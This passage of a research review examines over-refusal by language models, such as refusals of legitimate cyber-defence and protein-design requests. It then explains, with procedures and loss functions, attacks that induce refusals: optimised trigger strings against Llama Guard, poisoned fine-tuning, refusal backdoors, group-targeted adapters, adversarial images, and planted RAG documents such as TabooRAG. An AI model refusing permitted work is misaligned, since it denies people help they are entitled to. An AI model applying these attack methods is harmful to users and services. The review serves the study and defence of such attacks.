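Earlier refusals in a conversation can have a similar effect. Jordan collected prompts, labelled harmless or merely controversial, that each model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. If the conversation opened with a different prompt of this kind, the model became less likely to answer the next one. This happened in every model with at least 20 such prompts. Opening with an ordinary factual question didn't have this effect, so an earlier exchange alone can't explain it. Provoking one refusal might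 therefore make a model more likely to refuse later requests.

### Refusing the defenders

Over-refusal is especially likely to affect people who protect computer systems, because they use the same vocabulary as attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests made to language models during the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. Student teams in the competition defend live systems against professional attackers, so every request came from someone doing legitimate security work.

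Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%. By task, the models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (changing settings to make a system more secure), 34.3% about malware analysis, 22.7% about assessing vulnerabilities, 18.9% about responding to incidents and none about analysing logs.

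Campbell and colleagues compared requests with and without any of 11 words common in descriptions of attacks, such as "exploit" and "payload". The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained one of these words and 11.2% of those that didn't.

Telling the model that the work was authorised seemed to make refusal more likely. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition, a defending team or some other sign of permission, and 11.6% of the rest. They refused 50.0% of requests that contained both an attack word and a sign of permission, and 28.7% of those that contained only an attack word. Rewriting the requests to remove the signs of permission lowered the refusal rate from 21.8% to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to treat such claims as suspect because attackers often make them falsely, but they didn't test this explanation. Newer models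 may behave differently. In its system card, Anthropic criticises Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 but with looser safeguards, for accepting unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5.

The models' refusals depended on more than forbidden words. Campbell and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse. One that used numerical representations of each request's overall meaning ranked a refused request above an answered one about 83% of the time. One that used only the attack words and signs of permission did so 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This fits the refusal-trigger account, in which models also refuse requests that resemble the harmful ones used in training.

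The exact refusal rates are less reliable. A program counted a response as a refusal if it contained any of a list of phrases. Three of the researchers labelled 200 responses by hand, and the program agreed with their majority verdict on 80%. The program marked 50% of these responses as refusals, while the researchers marked 35%. Both figures are far above the overall rate of 12.2%, so the sample can't have been typical of the full data. Its error rate therefore can't simply be used to correct the other results.

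Campbell and colleagues argue that the patterns remain valid because the program only makes the rates too high. That would hold if it overcounted equally everywhere, which seems doubtful. One phrase it looks for is a warning that something "could be used for" a purpose, which might well appear in a helpful answer about an exploit. Some of the gap between requests with and without attack words may therefore come from the scoring.

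The requests in the two groups also weren't matched in pairs, so the groups may have differed in difficulty as well as vocabulary. The rewriting experiment is more convincing because it compared versions of the same tasks, although in the one example Campbell and colleagues print, the rewrite also changed the request's stated purpose.

### Must safety and over-refusal rise together?

OR-Bench found that, across 32 models, those that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Such a trade-off is unavoidable if a model gives each request a fixed danger score and refuses everything above a threshold, because lowering the threshold leads to more refusals of both kinds. But a model that scores requests more accurately can refuse more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones.

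Several results fit the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. On cybersecurity coding tests, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused harmless requests more often. When Xue and colleagues replaced their 248 requests with looser paraphrases, refusals of ordinary dialogue questions rose from 21% to 55%, while the success rate of harmful requests on one test fell from 8.0% to 3.5%.

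In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) found that AI models sometimes refuse harmless protein-design requests. They gave 19 models 47 tasks, each in three versions that differed mainly in the target protein. The benign version used an ordinary human protein, and the riskiest used a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated pathogen. Refusal rates for the benign versions ranged from 0% to 91.5%.

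Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33% of the benign versions and all of the riskiest ones. Its successor, Opus 4.7, refused 77% of the benign versions and again all of the riskiest, so over-refusal more than doubled with no measurable gain in safety. xAI's Grok 4.20 refused 3% of the benign versions and 82% of the riskiest.

The riskiest versions still described legitimate research, so it isn't clear that a model should refuse all of them. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 requests that any well-behaved model should refuse. Grok 4.20 and Opus 4.7 both refused all 15 in each of five trials. On this small set, Grok was as cautious as Opus 4.7, even though it refused far fewer benign requests.

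Jordan found that Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 mini refused similar shares of harmful requests, between 91% and 98% on each of three tests, but Gemini refused 19.3% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench's hard set and GPT-5 mini refused 25.9%. Better detection can also help. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* describes a detector that tracks activations through the layers of Llama 2. It caught 95% of disguised harmful requests and wrongly flagged 2% of OR-Bench prompts. So although the trade-off is common with current methods, developers can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other.

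### Average rates and the worst case

A model's over-refusal rate depends on which prompts the testers chose, and an attacker can choose different ones. Opus 5 and its guardrail together blocked 1.6% of the prompts in XSTest and 23.6% of those in OR-Bench's hard set, although both sets contain only prompts labelled harmless.

Small changes to a prompt, such as reordering its options, can affect refusals just as much. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) asked models to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. In one task about autonomy, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the certain outcome came first. Averaging the two orders would give a refusal rate of about 45% and hide this difference.

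An attacker can also keep trying. Suppose a model refuses one in a thousand of the harmless texts that an attacker might write. If the attempts are independent, the chance of finding at least one refused text in n attempts is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

An attacker who makes 3,000 attempts has about a 95% chance of finding at least one text that triggers a refusal. The attacker may need only one, because it can often be reused. When Jordan repeated harmless prompts that a model had refused once, the model usually refused them again, although the exact share depended on how the judges' disagreements were counted.

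Text that a model refuses on its own may not cause a refusal inside someone else's request. Attackers therefore have to look for text that still causes refusals when the rest of the request changes, and they can automate that search.

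## Can an attacker make a model or its filter refuse almost everything?

An attacker can make some filters refuse almost everything. Zhang and colleagues built an automatic search that found texts about 40 characters long that made Meta's guardrail Llama Guard 3 block 98.8% of the safe requests containing them. The same approach worked much less well on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Their 2024 paper, revised in 2025, was the first to describe the attack in full, and most of its results are for open models that anyone can download and study.

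### Searching for a universal trigger

In symbols, with f for the safeguard's verdict (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe), u for the user's message, t for the original template and t′ for the altered one, Zhang and colleagues' attacker wants the following for every safe message u:

f(u + t) = 0 and f(u + t′) = 1

Making a model or its filter refuse almost everything is difficult because the attacker doesn't know what the user will type. The added text has to cause a refusal whether the user enters a maths problem, a programming question or anything else.

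The paper considers four ways to attack:

- An attacker who has the safeguard's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, uses them to find text to put in the template.
- An attacker without the parameters looks for such text by sending requests and reading the replies.
- An attacker supplies training examples that teach the model to refuse in general.
- An attacker supplies training examples that teach the model to refuse when a certain phrase appears, then puts that phrase in the template.

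With the parameters, the search for a text goes like this:

1. The attacker collects safe messages on varied subjects. From a set of openly harmful requests, they pick the one that triggers the safeguard most reliably when they add it to those messages.
2. They make variants of it by replacing some tokens and deleting others. The parameters let them calculate which replacements should most increase the chance of an "unsafe" verdict.
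3. They throw away variants that block 60% or less of the test messages.
4. They score the remaining variants, keep the best one and return to step 2.

The score is a loss, so lower is better:

loss = average of −ln P + 0.0001 × length² + 0.1 × similarity

P is the probability that the safeguard assigns to an "unsafe" verdict, length is the number of characters, and similarity measures how close the variant is in meaning to the original harmful request.

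An openly dangerous request already triggers the safeguard, so most of the search is for ways to disguise it. A standard search method, without the deletions and the extra terms in the loss, produced texts of about 179 characters. The length penalty for a text that long is 3.2, far more than the loss rises when the safeguard becomes a little less certain. At 40 characters the penalty is 0.16. Cutting another ten characters would lower it by 0.07, about as much as the loss rises when P falls from near 1 to 0.93, so shortening the text much further would gain little.

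In one published run, the search started from a request about bombing a crowded place. After 50 rounds, it had reduced the request to a few disconnected words and fragments, including the name of a violent crime. When Zhang and colleagues added this text to a logic puzzle about assigning staff to departments, Llama Guard 3 labelled the puzzle as child exploitation.

### Results on filters and chatbots

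Zhang and colleagues tested Vicuna, an open chatbot whose refusals come from its training, and three generations of Llama Guard. The table shows the percentage of safe requests that each model blocked for each position of the added text. Each figure is an average over 20 searches.

| Safeguard | At the end | At the start | At a random point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 96.3 | 68.0 | 53.5 |
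| Llama Guard 2 | 97.2 | 92.3 | 79.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 98.8 | 94.4 | 83.5 |
| Vicuna | 99.9 | 99.8 | 94.3 |

Newer versions of Llama Guard were easier to trigger. The difference was small when the text came at the end, where even the first version blocked nearly everything, and large in the other positions. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to developers paying too little attention to false positives. That may be right, but the experiment didn't test the cause.

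Banning offensive words from templates would not have helped much. When the researchers barred the search from using a list of toxic words, it found slightly longer texts that still blocked 97.6% of requests on Llama Guard 3. Long user messages gave more protection because they diluted the added text. The attack worked best on short general questions and less well on programming and logic problems, which often exceeded 1,000 characters.

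Without access to the parameters, the attacker has to change words at random and check the result. This still got 85.1% of requests blocked on Llama Guard 3, with only about 12 characters added at the end. The attacker had some help, because the replacement words came from a list of words that had appeared often in the searches that used the parameters.

The attack was less effective on commercial chatbots. The same method made GPT-3.5 refuse up to 52.7% of safe requests and GPT-4o at most 15.5%. Tests on Google's Gemini gave similarly low rates. Zhang and colleagues also tried texts they had optimised on Llama Guard 3 on other models. The texts blocked 65.8% of requests on the closely related Llama Guard 2, but only 0.7% on GPT-4o.

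They suggest GPT-4o resisted the attack because it reasons about a request, which makes it less easily confused by meaningless fragments. They didn't test this theory, and GPT-4o is not a reasoning model in the usual sense of one that works through a problem at length before it answers. Lack of access to the model's parameters can't fully explain the resistance either, since the attack worked on Llama Guard 3 without that access. A simpler possibility is that a stronger language model is better at recognising a harmless question with some nonsense attached.

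An attacker might also exceed the 15.5%. The search without parameters accepted any variant that blocked more than 10% of the test messages and favoured short texts, so it gave up some blocking power for concealment. Someone with more room to hide text, such as in a long document, could leave a dangerous request intact, but the experiment doesn't measure how often GPT-4o would refuse in that case.

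Another way to find triggers is to exploit imbalances in a filter's training data. Many filters learn from one collection of attacks and another of harmless prompts, so a phrase that is common in only one of them can affect how the filter classifies a prompt. Schulz and Yeung (2025), in *EchoGram*, used this to write harmless prompts that an open-source filter for prompt injection flagged as malicious. They could fit the chosen words into natural-looking sentences, which would make the prompts harder to spot than a string of fragments. They wrote for HiddenLayer, a company that sells AI security products. They give a few examples of false alarms on one filter but don't report how often attempts succeed.

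### Getting the text into someone else's requests

All of Zhang and colleagues' text attacks require the attacker to insert text into the victim's requests, because attackers who add a trigger to their own messages block only themselves. In the paper's main scenario, the attacker therefore edits the template stored on the victim's computer.

Software flaws could make this possible. Zhang and colleagues examined AnythingLLM, a program for building applications on language models, and counted 46 publicly recorded security flaws, most involving improper access to files. They used it to build an application that solved maths problems with Llama 3 and checked requests with Llama Guard 3. After they altered the template, almost every request failed. If part of a larger system feeds file contents to a model, an attacker who controls a file may not need to alter the template.

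Someone who can write files on a victim's computer could usually do more harm than blocking a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues answer that the attack is stealthier than something like shutting the program down. A user who sees refusals may reasonably blame the model's caution, because models often refuse harmless requests anyway. But the attack is easy to undo by deleting the added text from the template. The attack is much more worrying where outsiders can add text without breaking in.

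Zhang and colleagues tried two automatic defences, and both did badly. Researchers had designed them against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get harmful requests past a safeguard. One makes random changes to the text, which are meant to stop a finely tuned trigger from working. The other adds text optimised to counteract the attacker's. At best, they lowered the attack's success rate to about 40%. They also made the filter nearly useless on ordinary traffic, where it caught less than 30% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged more than 10% of harmless ones.

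### Training a model to refuse

An attacker who can influence a model's training can create a trigger instead of searching for one. Developers often fine-tune a finished model, training it further on a smaller set of examples to suit it to a particular job. If some of those examples pair ordinary questions with refusals, the model may learn to refuse.

Zhang and colleagues poisoned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. After training with ten poisoned examples, GPT-3.5 refused 57.4% of safe requests and GPT-4o refused 2.3%. They then added a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger was a bland, polite instruction like those in many templates. When safe requests included it, GPT-3.5 refused 77.8% of them and GPT-4o refused 12.5%. They conclude that backdoors work better than plain poisoning, but the backdoor version used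 20 examples instead of ten, which could account for some of the improvement.

Open models are easier to corrupt. *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a set of standard tests for backdoors, includes one in which the attacker trains a model to apologise and refuse whenever a trigger appears. One kind of trigger made a chat version of Llama 2 refuse 94.5% of the time, compared with 2.5% without the trigger. Two other kinds reached 99% and 55% on the same model. The low rate without a trigger makes a backdoor hard to find, because a developer who tests the model on ordinary questions will see almost nothing wrong.

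The refusals can also look innocent. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) described AutoPoison, an automated way to produce poisoned examples. The attacker asks a second model to explain why it can't answer an ordinary question, so its refusal includes a reason that fits the question. The attacker then pairs that refusal with the original question, leaving out the request for an explanation.

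The researchers trained small open models on sets of 52,000 examples, 1% to 10% of which were of this kind. The models then gave new excuses for not answering questions that had not appeared in training. One declined to name the largest state in the US, saying it had no access to current information, and declined to explain how to repair an air conditioner, saying it had no access to the unit. For comparison, the researchers tried poisoning the data with one stock apology instead. As the share of these apologies grew, the models gave fewer refusals with reasons, and their answers fitted the questions less well.

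Most of these excuses are about a lack of ability rather than a danger, so they are a borderline case of a safety mechanism overreacting. They matter here because they are believable. A user who gets the same apology to every question will suspect a fault, but one who gets a sensible-sounding excuse may conclude that the model can't do the job.

Refusal backdoors may also be unusually hard to remove. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) compared several kinds of backdoor and found that those that cause refusals were more resistant to suppression methods, one of which steers a model's activations away from the unwanted behaviour. According to the paper, this is probably because the backdoor reuses the mechanism behind the model's genuine refusals, so weakening one tends to weaken the other.

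### Refusals aimed at one topic or group

People soon notice a model that refuses everything. Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025), in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, instead trained models to refuse only questions about a chosen subject or from a chosen group, and to behave normally otherwise. Their targets were men, the US Democratic Party, gamers and lawyers.

The researchers used adapters, small files of extra parameters that change a model's behaviour without retraining all of it. Developers share adapters on sites such as Hugging Face, so an attacker could upload a poisoned one for others to build on. Each adapter's training set had 10,000 examples. Most were ordinary instructions with helpful answers, 300 were genuine safety examples, and up to 1,200 came from the poisoned set. They also took the refused questions, swapped in a different group (women instead of men, for instance)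 and supplied normal answers. This trained the model to refuse based on the group rather than the kind of question.

With 12% of the data poisoned, four small open models refused 88% to 91% of questions about the targets and about 2% of unrelated ones. Their scores for helpfulness and safety stayed about the same. With 2% poisoned, one of the models still refused 68% of questions about the targets. A narrower target required less poisoned data. With only 0.2% poisoned, two models refused 73% and 76% of questions about the Democratic Party's healthcare policy.

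They also tested an application built on a poisoned adapter. The application was ChatDoctor, an open medical chatbot that asks patients for details including their ethnicity. The researchers poisoned 1% of the adapter's data and then trained the model on 10,000 exchanges between doctors and patients. The resulting model refused 23% of questions from patients who gave their ethnicity as South Asian, but rarely refused the same questions from anyone else.

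One CV-screening system first asked a model to summarise each CV, then judged the candidate from the summary. The researchers trained the model to refuse to summarise the CVs of Stanford graduates. A refusal lists no qualifications, so the candidate scored badly. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the system rejected 27% of suitable Stanford graduates, but only 2% when the same CVs named a different university. An employer would see that the candidate was rejected but might never see the model's refusal.

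Further training weakened the effect but did not remove it. After 150 passes through 1,000 examples about cricket, a poisoned model still refused 19% to 27% of questions about its targets.

The defences that Al Mamun and colleagues tried were designed for other kinds of poisoning, and they mostly failed:

- A scanner that inspects an adapter's parameters passed all ten poisoned adapters as harmless, even though the researchers had shown it similar ones in training. It correctly flagged adapters with other kinds of poisoning.
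- A classifier that looks for unusual activations had an accuracy of between 5% and 13%, compared with at least 98% for other backdoors. Guessing would score 50% on an even mix of normal and refused prompts, so these figures probably give the share of refused prompts that it caught. It had learned from refusals about men and then faced refusals about the Democratic Party, which is a fair test, since a defender wouldn't know the target either.
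- A filter that removes the training examples a model finds most surprising did no better than chance. Discarding half the data removed 48% of the poisoned examples.

The failure of the last defence helps to explain why the attack needs so little data. A model with safety training already refuses some requests, so an example of a refusal is close to what it already produces. The attacker only has to extend this behaviour to a new subject. An analysis of the poisoned models' activations is consistent with this explanation, as it found a new refusal direction for the targeted topic.

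The low poisoning shares matter less in the adapter scenario, because someone who builds an adapter controls all of its training data and doesn't need to keep the poison down to 1%. They matter when an attacker can contribute only part of the data, as in federated learning, where several participants train copies of a model on their own data and a server averages the results. With one malicious participant out of ten, the shared model refused 59% of questions about the targets. This rose to 66% when the attacker also changed the training objective to reward those refusals more heavily.

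### Images that set off refusals

Many models accept pictures as well as text, so an attacker can hide a trigger in a picture. The attacker doesn't need access to users' conversations, because people download images from strangers and upload them to chatbots themselves.

Shao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Refusing Safe Prompts for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, imagined a company that wants to make a competitor's model look bad. The company posts ordinary-looking images online. When people ask about them, the competitor's model refuses, while the company's own model answers normally.

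To make such an image, the attacker looks for a small change δ to a picture x that solves this problem:

maximise the average of P(refusal | x + δ, q) over sample questions q, with every colour value changing by at most 8

Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8 allows a change of about 3% of the full range. The sample questions stand in for the user's real questions, and the attacker can have a language model write them. The attacker needs the target model's parameters to calculate which changes help. Optimising one image took about 46 minutes on a graphics processor.

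On four open models, the altered images caused refusals 93% of the time when the attacker knew the user's exact question, and 88% when the attacker had only general questions to work with. They caused refusals 86% of the time even when the question was unrelated to the image. This could affect someone who asks about an image and then changes the subject in the same conversation, because the image stays in the model's context.

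The countermeasures reduced accuracy. Adding random noise to every image made refusals rarer but lowered one model's accuracy on unaltered images from 92% to about 80%. Cleaning images with a separate AI model lowered it to 78%. Training the model on altered images also lowered accuracy, and it brought refusals down only to about 60%.

Those experiments targeted the models that answer questions. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, targeted guardrails that check images and text before they reach such a model. They first tried the method of Shao and colleagues. It worked well on the sample questions used to build the images, but the guardrails blocked only 62% to 69% of realistic requests that the attacker hadn't anticipated, because the images were too closely fitted to the samples.

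Shi and colleagues improved on this by also pushing the image's internal representation towards those of many unsafe pictures. A guardrail tends to block a request with a strongly unsafe image regardless of the text, so the exact question matters less. The attack succeeded 38% of the time when guided by one unsafe picture and 85% when guided by 100. In one set of tests, four guardrails blocked between 76% and 86% of realistic requests with the altered images. The same guardrails had passed nearly all of the original images.

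These tests allowed changes of up to 16 colour levels, twice the limit that Shao and colleagues used, though a limit of 8 worked almost as well. Shi and colleagues call the changes imperceptible, based on sample images and a computed measure of visual difference. Ordinary image processing didn't remove the trigger. Compressing the images reduced the success rate on one guardrail from 78% to 71%, and smoothing them reduced it to 61%.

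The attacker can also choose which violation the filter reports. Using only violent pictures as guides, Shi and colleagues made Llama Guard's image version report harmless photos as violent crimes 81% of the time. With only sexual pictures as guides, it reported harmless photos as sex-related crimes 80% of the time. This could be worse than a refusal for the person who uploads the photo, because some services suspend accounts over such content.

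### Which triggers carry over to other models?

Triggers optimised for one model seldom work on another. Shi and colleagues' images succeeded less than 4% of the time on guardrails other than the one they were made for, and Shao and colleagues' images rarely affected models they hadn't targeted. Both teams consider this an advantage for an attacker with a competing model, because that model stays unharmed. It also gives some protection to companies that keep their models' parameters secret. The protection weakens when models are closely related, as the two newer versions of Llama Guard are, or when the attacker optimises for several models at once. In a small test with ten images, Shao and colleagues made single images that caused refusals at least 80% of the time on each of three models.

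Text that exploits a safeguard's task transfers better between models. *From Shield to Target* delays guardrails with planted text that imitates the structure of their own analysis. The researchers optimised the text on a single open model, and it worked on eight different guardrails, slowing complete systems by up to 148 times. Hiding a model's parameters therefore doesn't always prevent such attacks.

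Zendel and colleagues didn't need to tune their fake safety warnings to a particular model. They tested the same set of reviews on six models, several from 2026, and the share of choices they steered ranged from 22.5% on Claude Haiku 4.5 to 86.5% on a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. These rates count steered choices rather than refusals, so they aren't comparable with the 15.5% on GPT-4o. But they suggest that a stronger model's ability to ignore meaningless fragments offers little protection against a false warning that makes sense.

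## Can one planted document silence an assistant that searches for its answers?

One planted document can stop an assistant from answering a question, but it usually works only for the question the attacker targeted. The attack affects assistants that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from documents fetched for each question. Companies use RAG to let staff query internal files, and search services use it to answer from web pages. An attacker who can add text to those sources can plant a blocking document, which makes the model refuse to answer.

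### How a planted document reaches the answer

Suppose someone asks a RAG system who wrote the Britney Spears song "...Baby One More Time". The system works in three steps:

1. Before any question arrives, an embedding model turns every document in the collection into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
2. The system turns the question into a vector too, and fetches the documents whose vectors are closest to it, often five of them.
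3. A language model receives the question and the fetched documents. Its instructions usually tell it to answer from the documents, or to say "I don't know" if they don't contain the answer.

Normally the model would read a few articles about the song and name Max Martin. To prevent this, a blocking document has to meet two conditions. The system must retrieve it, and the model must then decline to answer. An attack's success rate is therefore a product:

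success rate = share of questions for which the system retrieves the document × share of those for which the model declines

An attacker can fairly easily get a planted document retrieved by including the user's question in it, because retrieval systems look for text that resembles the question. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, copied the question to the top of each blocking document, and their systems retrieved more than 97% of the documents. The systems never retrieved the same documents for a different question.

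Making the model decline is harder, since the other fetched documents may well contain the answer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, used the song question in an attack called TabooRAG. Their document restated the question, then falsely claimed that harassers were using the songwriter's name to find and threaten that person. It contained no instructions for the model, but the model declined to give the name, citing safety.

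Shafran and colleagues suggest who might want to silence an assistant this way. A business owner could keep bad reviews out of an AI summary, someone with a criminal record could suppress questions about it, and an employee could hide customers' complaints. A refusal also attracts less suspicion than a wrong answer, because it contains no claim that anyone can check.

### Jamming by trial and error

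Shafran and colleagues call their own attack jamming. The attacker can question the system and edit one document, but doesn't know which models the system uses. The document consists of the question followed by 50 tokens, which the attacker improves by trial and error:

1. Pick one of the 50 tokens at random and choose 32 possible replacements.
2. Put each version of the document in the collection, ask the system the question and record the reply.
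3. Keep the version whose reply is closest in meaning to a standard refusal, then start again.

The search took 160 rounds on average, so producing a single document requires sending the target about 5,000 questions. Many services would limit or notice that much traffic.

In tests on six small and medium-sized open models, jamming blocked 28% to 73% of questions, depending on the model, the document collection and the kind of refusal the attacker aimed for. The planted documents rarely worked on models they weren't built for. They succeeded at most 19% of the time when moved between the six models, and at most 13% of the time on larger or commercial models such as GPT-4o.

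Jamming documents are also easy to spot because the added tokens are gibberish. Their perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text, averaged 291, compared with 16 for genuine documents. Rewording the question cut the attack's success rate to between 2% and 16%, even though the system usually still retrieved the jamming document. Fetching more documents also lowered the rate, which on one model fell from 72% with three documents to 26% with ten.

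A plain instruction to ignore the other documents often worked better than jamming, blocking answers to up to 90% of questions, and the attacker didn't have to search for effective wording. But developers can train models to disregard instructions in fetched text. In tests on 20 questions, one such method, SecAlign, limited plain instructions to blocking at most 10% of answers and jamming to at most 20%. Another, StruQ, weakened plain instructions on two of three models but made jamming more effective in eight of nine settings.

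Shafran and colleagues found that Llama 2, which a safety benchmark ranked as the most trustworthy of three small models, was the easiest to jam. They argue that a model trained to avoid unsafe answers is easier to push into refusing. Three models are too few to establish this, but the result does show that a model with a good safety score can still be easy to jam.

### Forbidden requests and false warnings

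MutedRAG, described in *Hoist with His Own Petard* (Suo, Shang and colleagues, 2025), doesn't require the attacker to search for effective wording. The planted document repeats the user's question, then directs the model to a plainly forbidden request, such as one for help building a bomb. If the model turns to that request, it refuses and leaves the user's question unanswered.

Suo and colleagues tested the attack on thousands of questions from three standard collections. On GPT-4, it blocked 79.3% of questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, but only 25.4% from Natural Questions, a set of ordinary factual questions, and 24.6% from MS MARCO, a set of web searches. An attacker who knows the retriever's parameters can use one document against several similar questions. In HotpotQA, 785 planted texts were enough to target 3,724 questions.

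Rewording the question didn't help against MutedRAG, and on GPT-3.5 it raised the attack's success rate from 94.7% to 97.1%. A filter for duplicate documents caught nothing, because each document contained a different question. Measuring perplexity did expose the documents, because their parts fit together awkwardly.

WDoS, short for "white denial of service", replaces the forbidden request with a false safety warning. The warning says that the other documents are badly distorted and tells the model to refuse for safety. *SafeRAG* (Liang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested the attack on 100 questions about Chinese news. It succeeded on 84% of them with GPT-4 and 72% with GPT-4o, but never with two small Chinese models. The paper suggests that stronger models may be more sensitive to such warnings. By default, the model saw only one other document, so there was little other text to counter the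 warning. A filter that condensed the fetched text removed the warnings, but another filter made almost no difference.

### Inventing a risk

MutedRAG and WDoS both give the model explicit instructions, which a prompt-injection filter could detect. TabooRAG avoids this by describing an invented risk that leads the model to refuse without being told to. It extends the effect that *COVER* found with sensitive passages by having the attacker write the passage to suit the question.

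The attacker tests the attack on a substitute they build, never on the target itself. A language model writes four mock documents about the question, two of which contain an answer. It then drafts a blocking document of about 100 words that connects the question to physical harm, discrimination or a legal problem. The draft has to rank near the top among the mock documents and make a substitute model decline to answer. If it fails, the language model tries again, up to 40 attempts in total. Approaches that work go into a library for use on similar questions.

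Li and colleagues published the attack in March 2026 and have since extended their tests to nine models. They planted one document for each of 600 questions, 200 from each of the three collections that Suo and colleagues used. Against GPT-5.2, the attack succeeded on 76.3% of questions from Natural Questions, 68.5% from MS MARCO and 94.5% from HotpotQA. Across all nine models and three collections, its success rate ranged from 46.0% to 94.5% and averaged 66.2%.

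These percentages leave out questions that a model couldn't answer even without an attack. That leaves 108, 153 and 65 questions for GPT-5.2, so its HotpotQA result covers only about a third of the original 200.

Retrieval was the main obstacle to the attack in the other two collections. The system retrieved 82.4% of the blocking documents for Natural Questions and 70.6% for MS MARCO. GPT-5.2 declined to answer more than 90% of the time when the system retrieved the document (the success rate divided by the retrieval rate).

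Without the library of past approaches, the attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 76.3% to 46.3%. A fixed library of 20 approaches recovered nearly all of that loss. The attack needs about nine language model calls per question, compared with about 3,900 for jamming in the same tests.

Telling the model to be careful sometimes made the attack more effective. When Li and colleagues gave the target model instructions that emphasised safe and harmless answers, the attack's success rate rose from about 62% to 81% on Llama 3 and from about 64% to 75% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It fell on some other models and barely changed on GPT-5.2.

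### How the older attacks have aged

Li and colleagues ran the earlier attacks under the same conditions as their own. The table shows results on GPT-5.2 as percentages of the questions it could normally answer. For the screened results, new documents were checked before entering the collection by Meta's Prompt-Guard, a small classifier for detecting prompt injection.

| Attack | Collection | Retrieved | Success | Success after screening |
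|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Natural Questions | 96.3 | 21.5 | 5.0 |
| Jamming | HotpotQA | 98.5 | 25.2 | 6.5 |
| MutedRAG | Natural Questions | 94.4 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| MutedRAG | HotpotQA | 100.0 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| WDoS | Natural Questions | 36.1 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| WDoS | HotpotQA | 100.0 | 87.7 | 0.0 |
| TabooRAG | Natural Questions | 82.4 | 76.3 | 73.1 |
| TabooRAG | HotpotQA | 100.0 | 94.5 | 76.0 |

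MutedRAG blocked 79.3% of HotpotQA questions on GPT-4 in the original paper, but only 4.6% (three of 65) on GPT-5.2 in later tests. The system nearly always retrieved the planted request, but GPT-5.2 rarely followed it. The two tests used different instructions to the model and very different numbers of questions, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. However, the later tests also included Llama 3, an older and much smaller model, on which MutedRAG still blocked 68.4% of HotpotQA questions. The change of model therefore explains much of the drop.

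WDoS failed for a different reason, which is that its false warning contains an explicit instruction that Prompt-Guard detects. GPT-5.2 still followed the warning most of the time when it received one. On HotpotQA, screening cut the attack's success rate from 87.7% to zero.

Screening did little to reduce TabooRAG's success rate, which averaged 62.1% afterward and was still the highest for every combination of model and collection. The attack may also become less effective once developers train models or filters on documents like these. The nine models tested included no Claude or Gemini model, and nothing from OpenAI newer than GPT-5.2.

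### Refusal or honest doubt?

An attack succeeds in these tests if the model answered the question before the attack but doesn't answer it afterward. Both "I don't know" and refusals that mention safety count as not answering. However, an "I don't know" might mean only that the planted document pushed a better document out of the top five search results.

Li and colleagues tested whether TabooRAG depends on crowding out the answer by also giving the model every document known to contain it. The attack still stopped GPT-5.2 from answering 77.8% of the questions in the Natural Questions dataset. The success rate of a rival attack that plants five documents per question fell from 42.8% to 3.7%, so that attack, unlike TabooRAG, had depended on crowding out the answer.

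The researchers also looked at 212 cases in which a model under attack had replied "I don't know". When they removed the instruction that suggested those words and asked again, 206 of the replies became explicit refusals. They conclude that the model had been refusing for safety reasons and had used the wording its instructions suggested. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't explain how they distinguished a safety refusal from a longer way of saying that the documents were inconclusive. The paper also doesn't name the model, but if it was GPT-5.2, most of the headline successes were originally worded as "I don't know".

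Some of the replies were reasonable. One test question asked which tea brands are safe, and the blocking document described investigations into contaminated and counterfeit tea. The model replied that it couldn't reliably name safe brands from the documents it had. A careful person with the same documents might have said much the same. Ignoring such reports would be dangerous when they were true, whereas a refusal to say who wrote a famous song is much harder to defend.

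GPT-5.2 sorted all 600 test questions and rated 84.7% as far from any risk, like the one about the song. The rest were harmless but close to a sensitive subject. They made up 32% of the questions from MS MARCO, which contains many health searches. Li and colleagues don't report success separately for the two groups, so their results don't show how often a model refused a question without good reason.

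### Why the documents work on different models

Jamming documents rarely worked on a second model, but TabooRAG's usually did. Li and colleagues tested their drafts on a substitute model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and the finished documents blocked answers to 83.3% of questions from the Natural Questions dataset on the far more capable GPT-5.2. Across all pairings of different substitute and target models, the success rate ranged from 42% to 85%.

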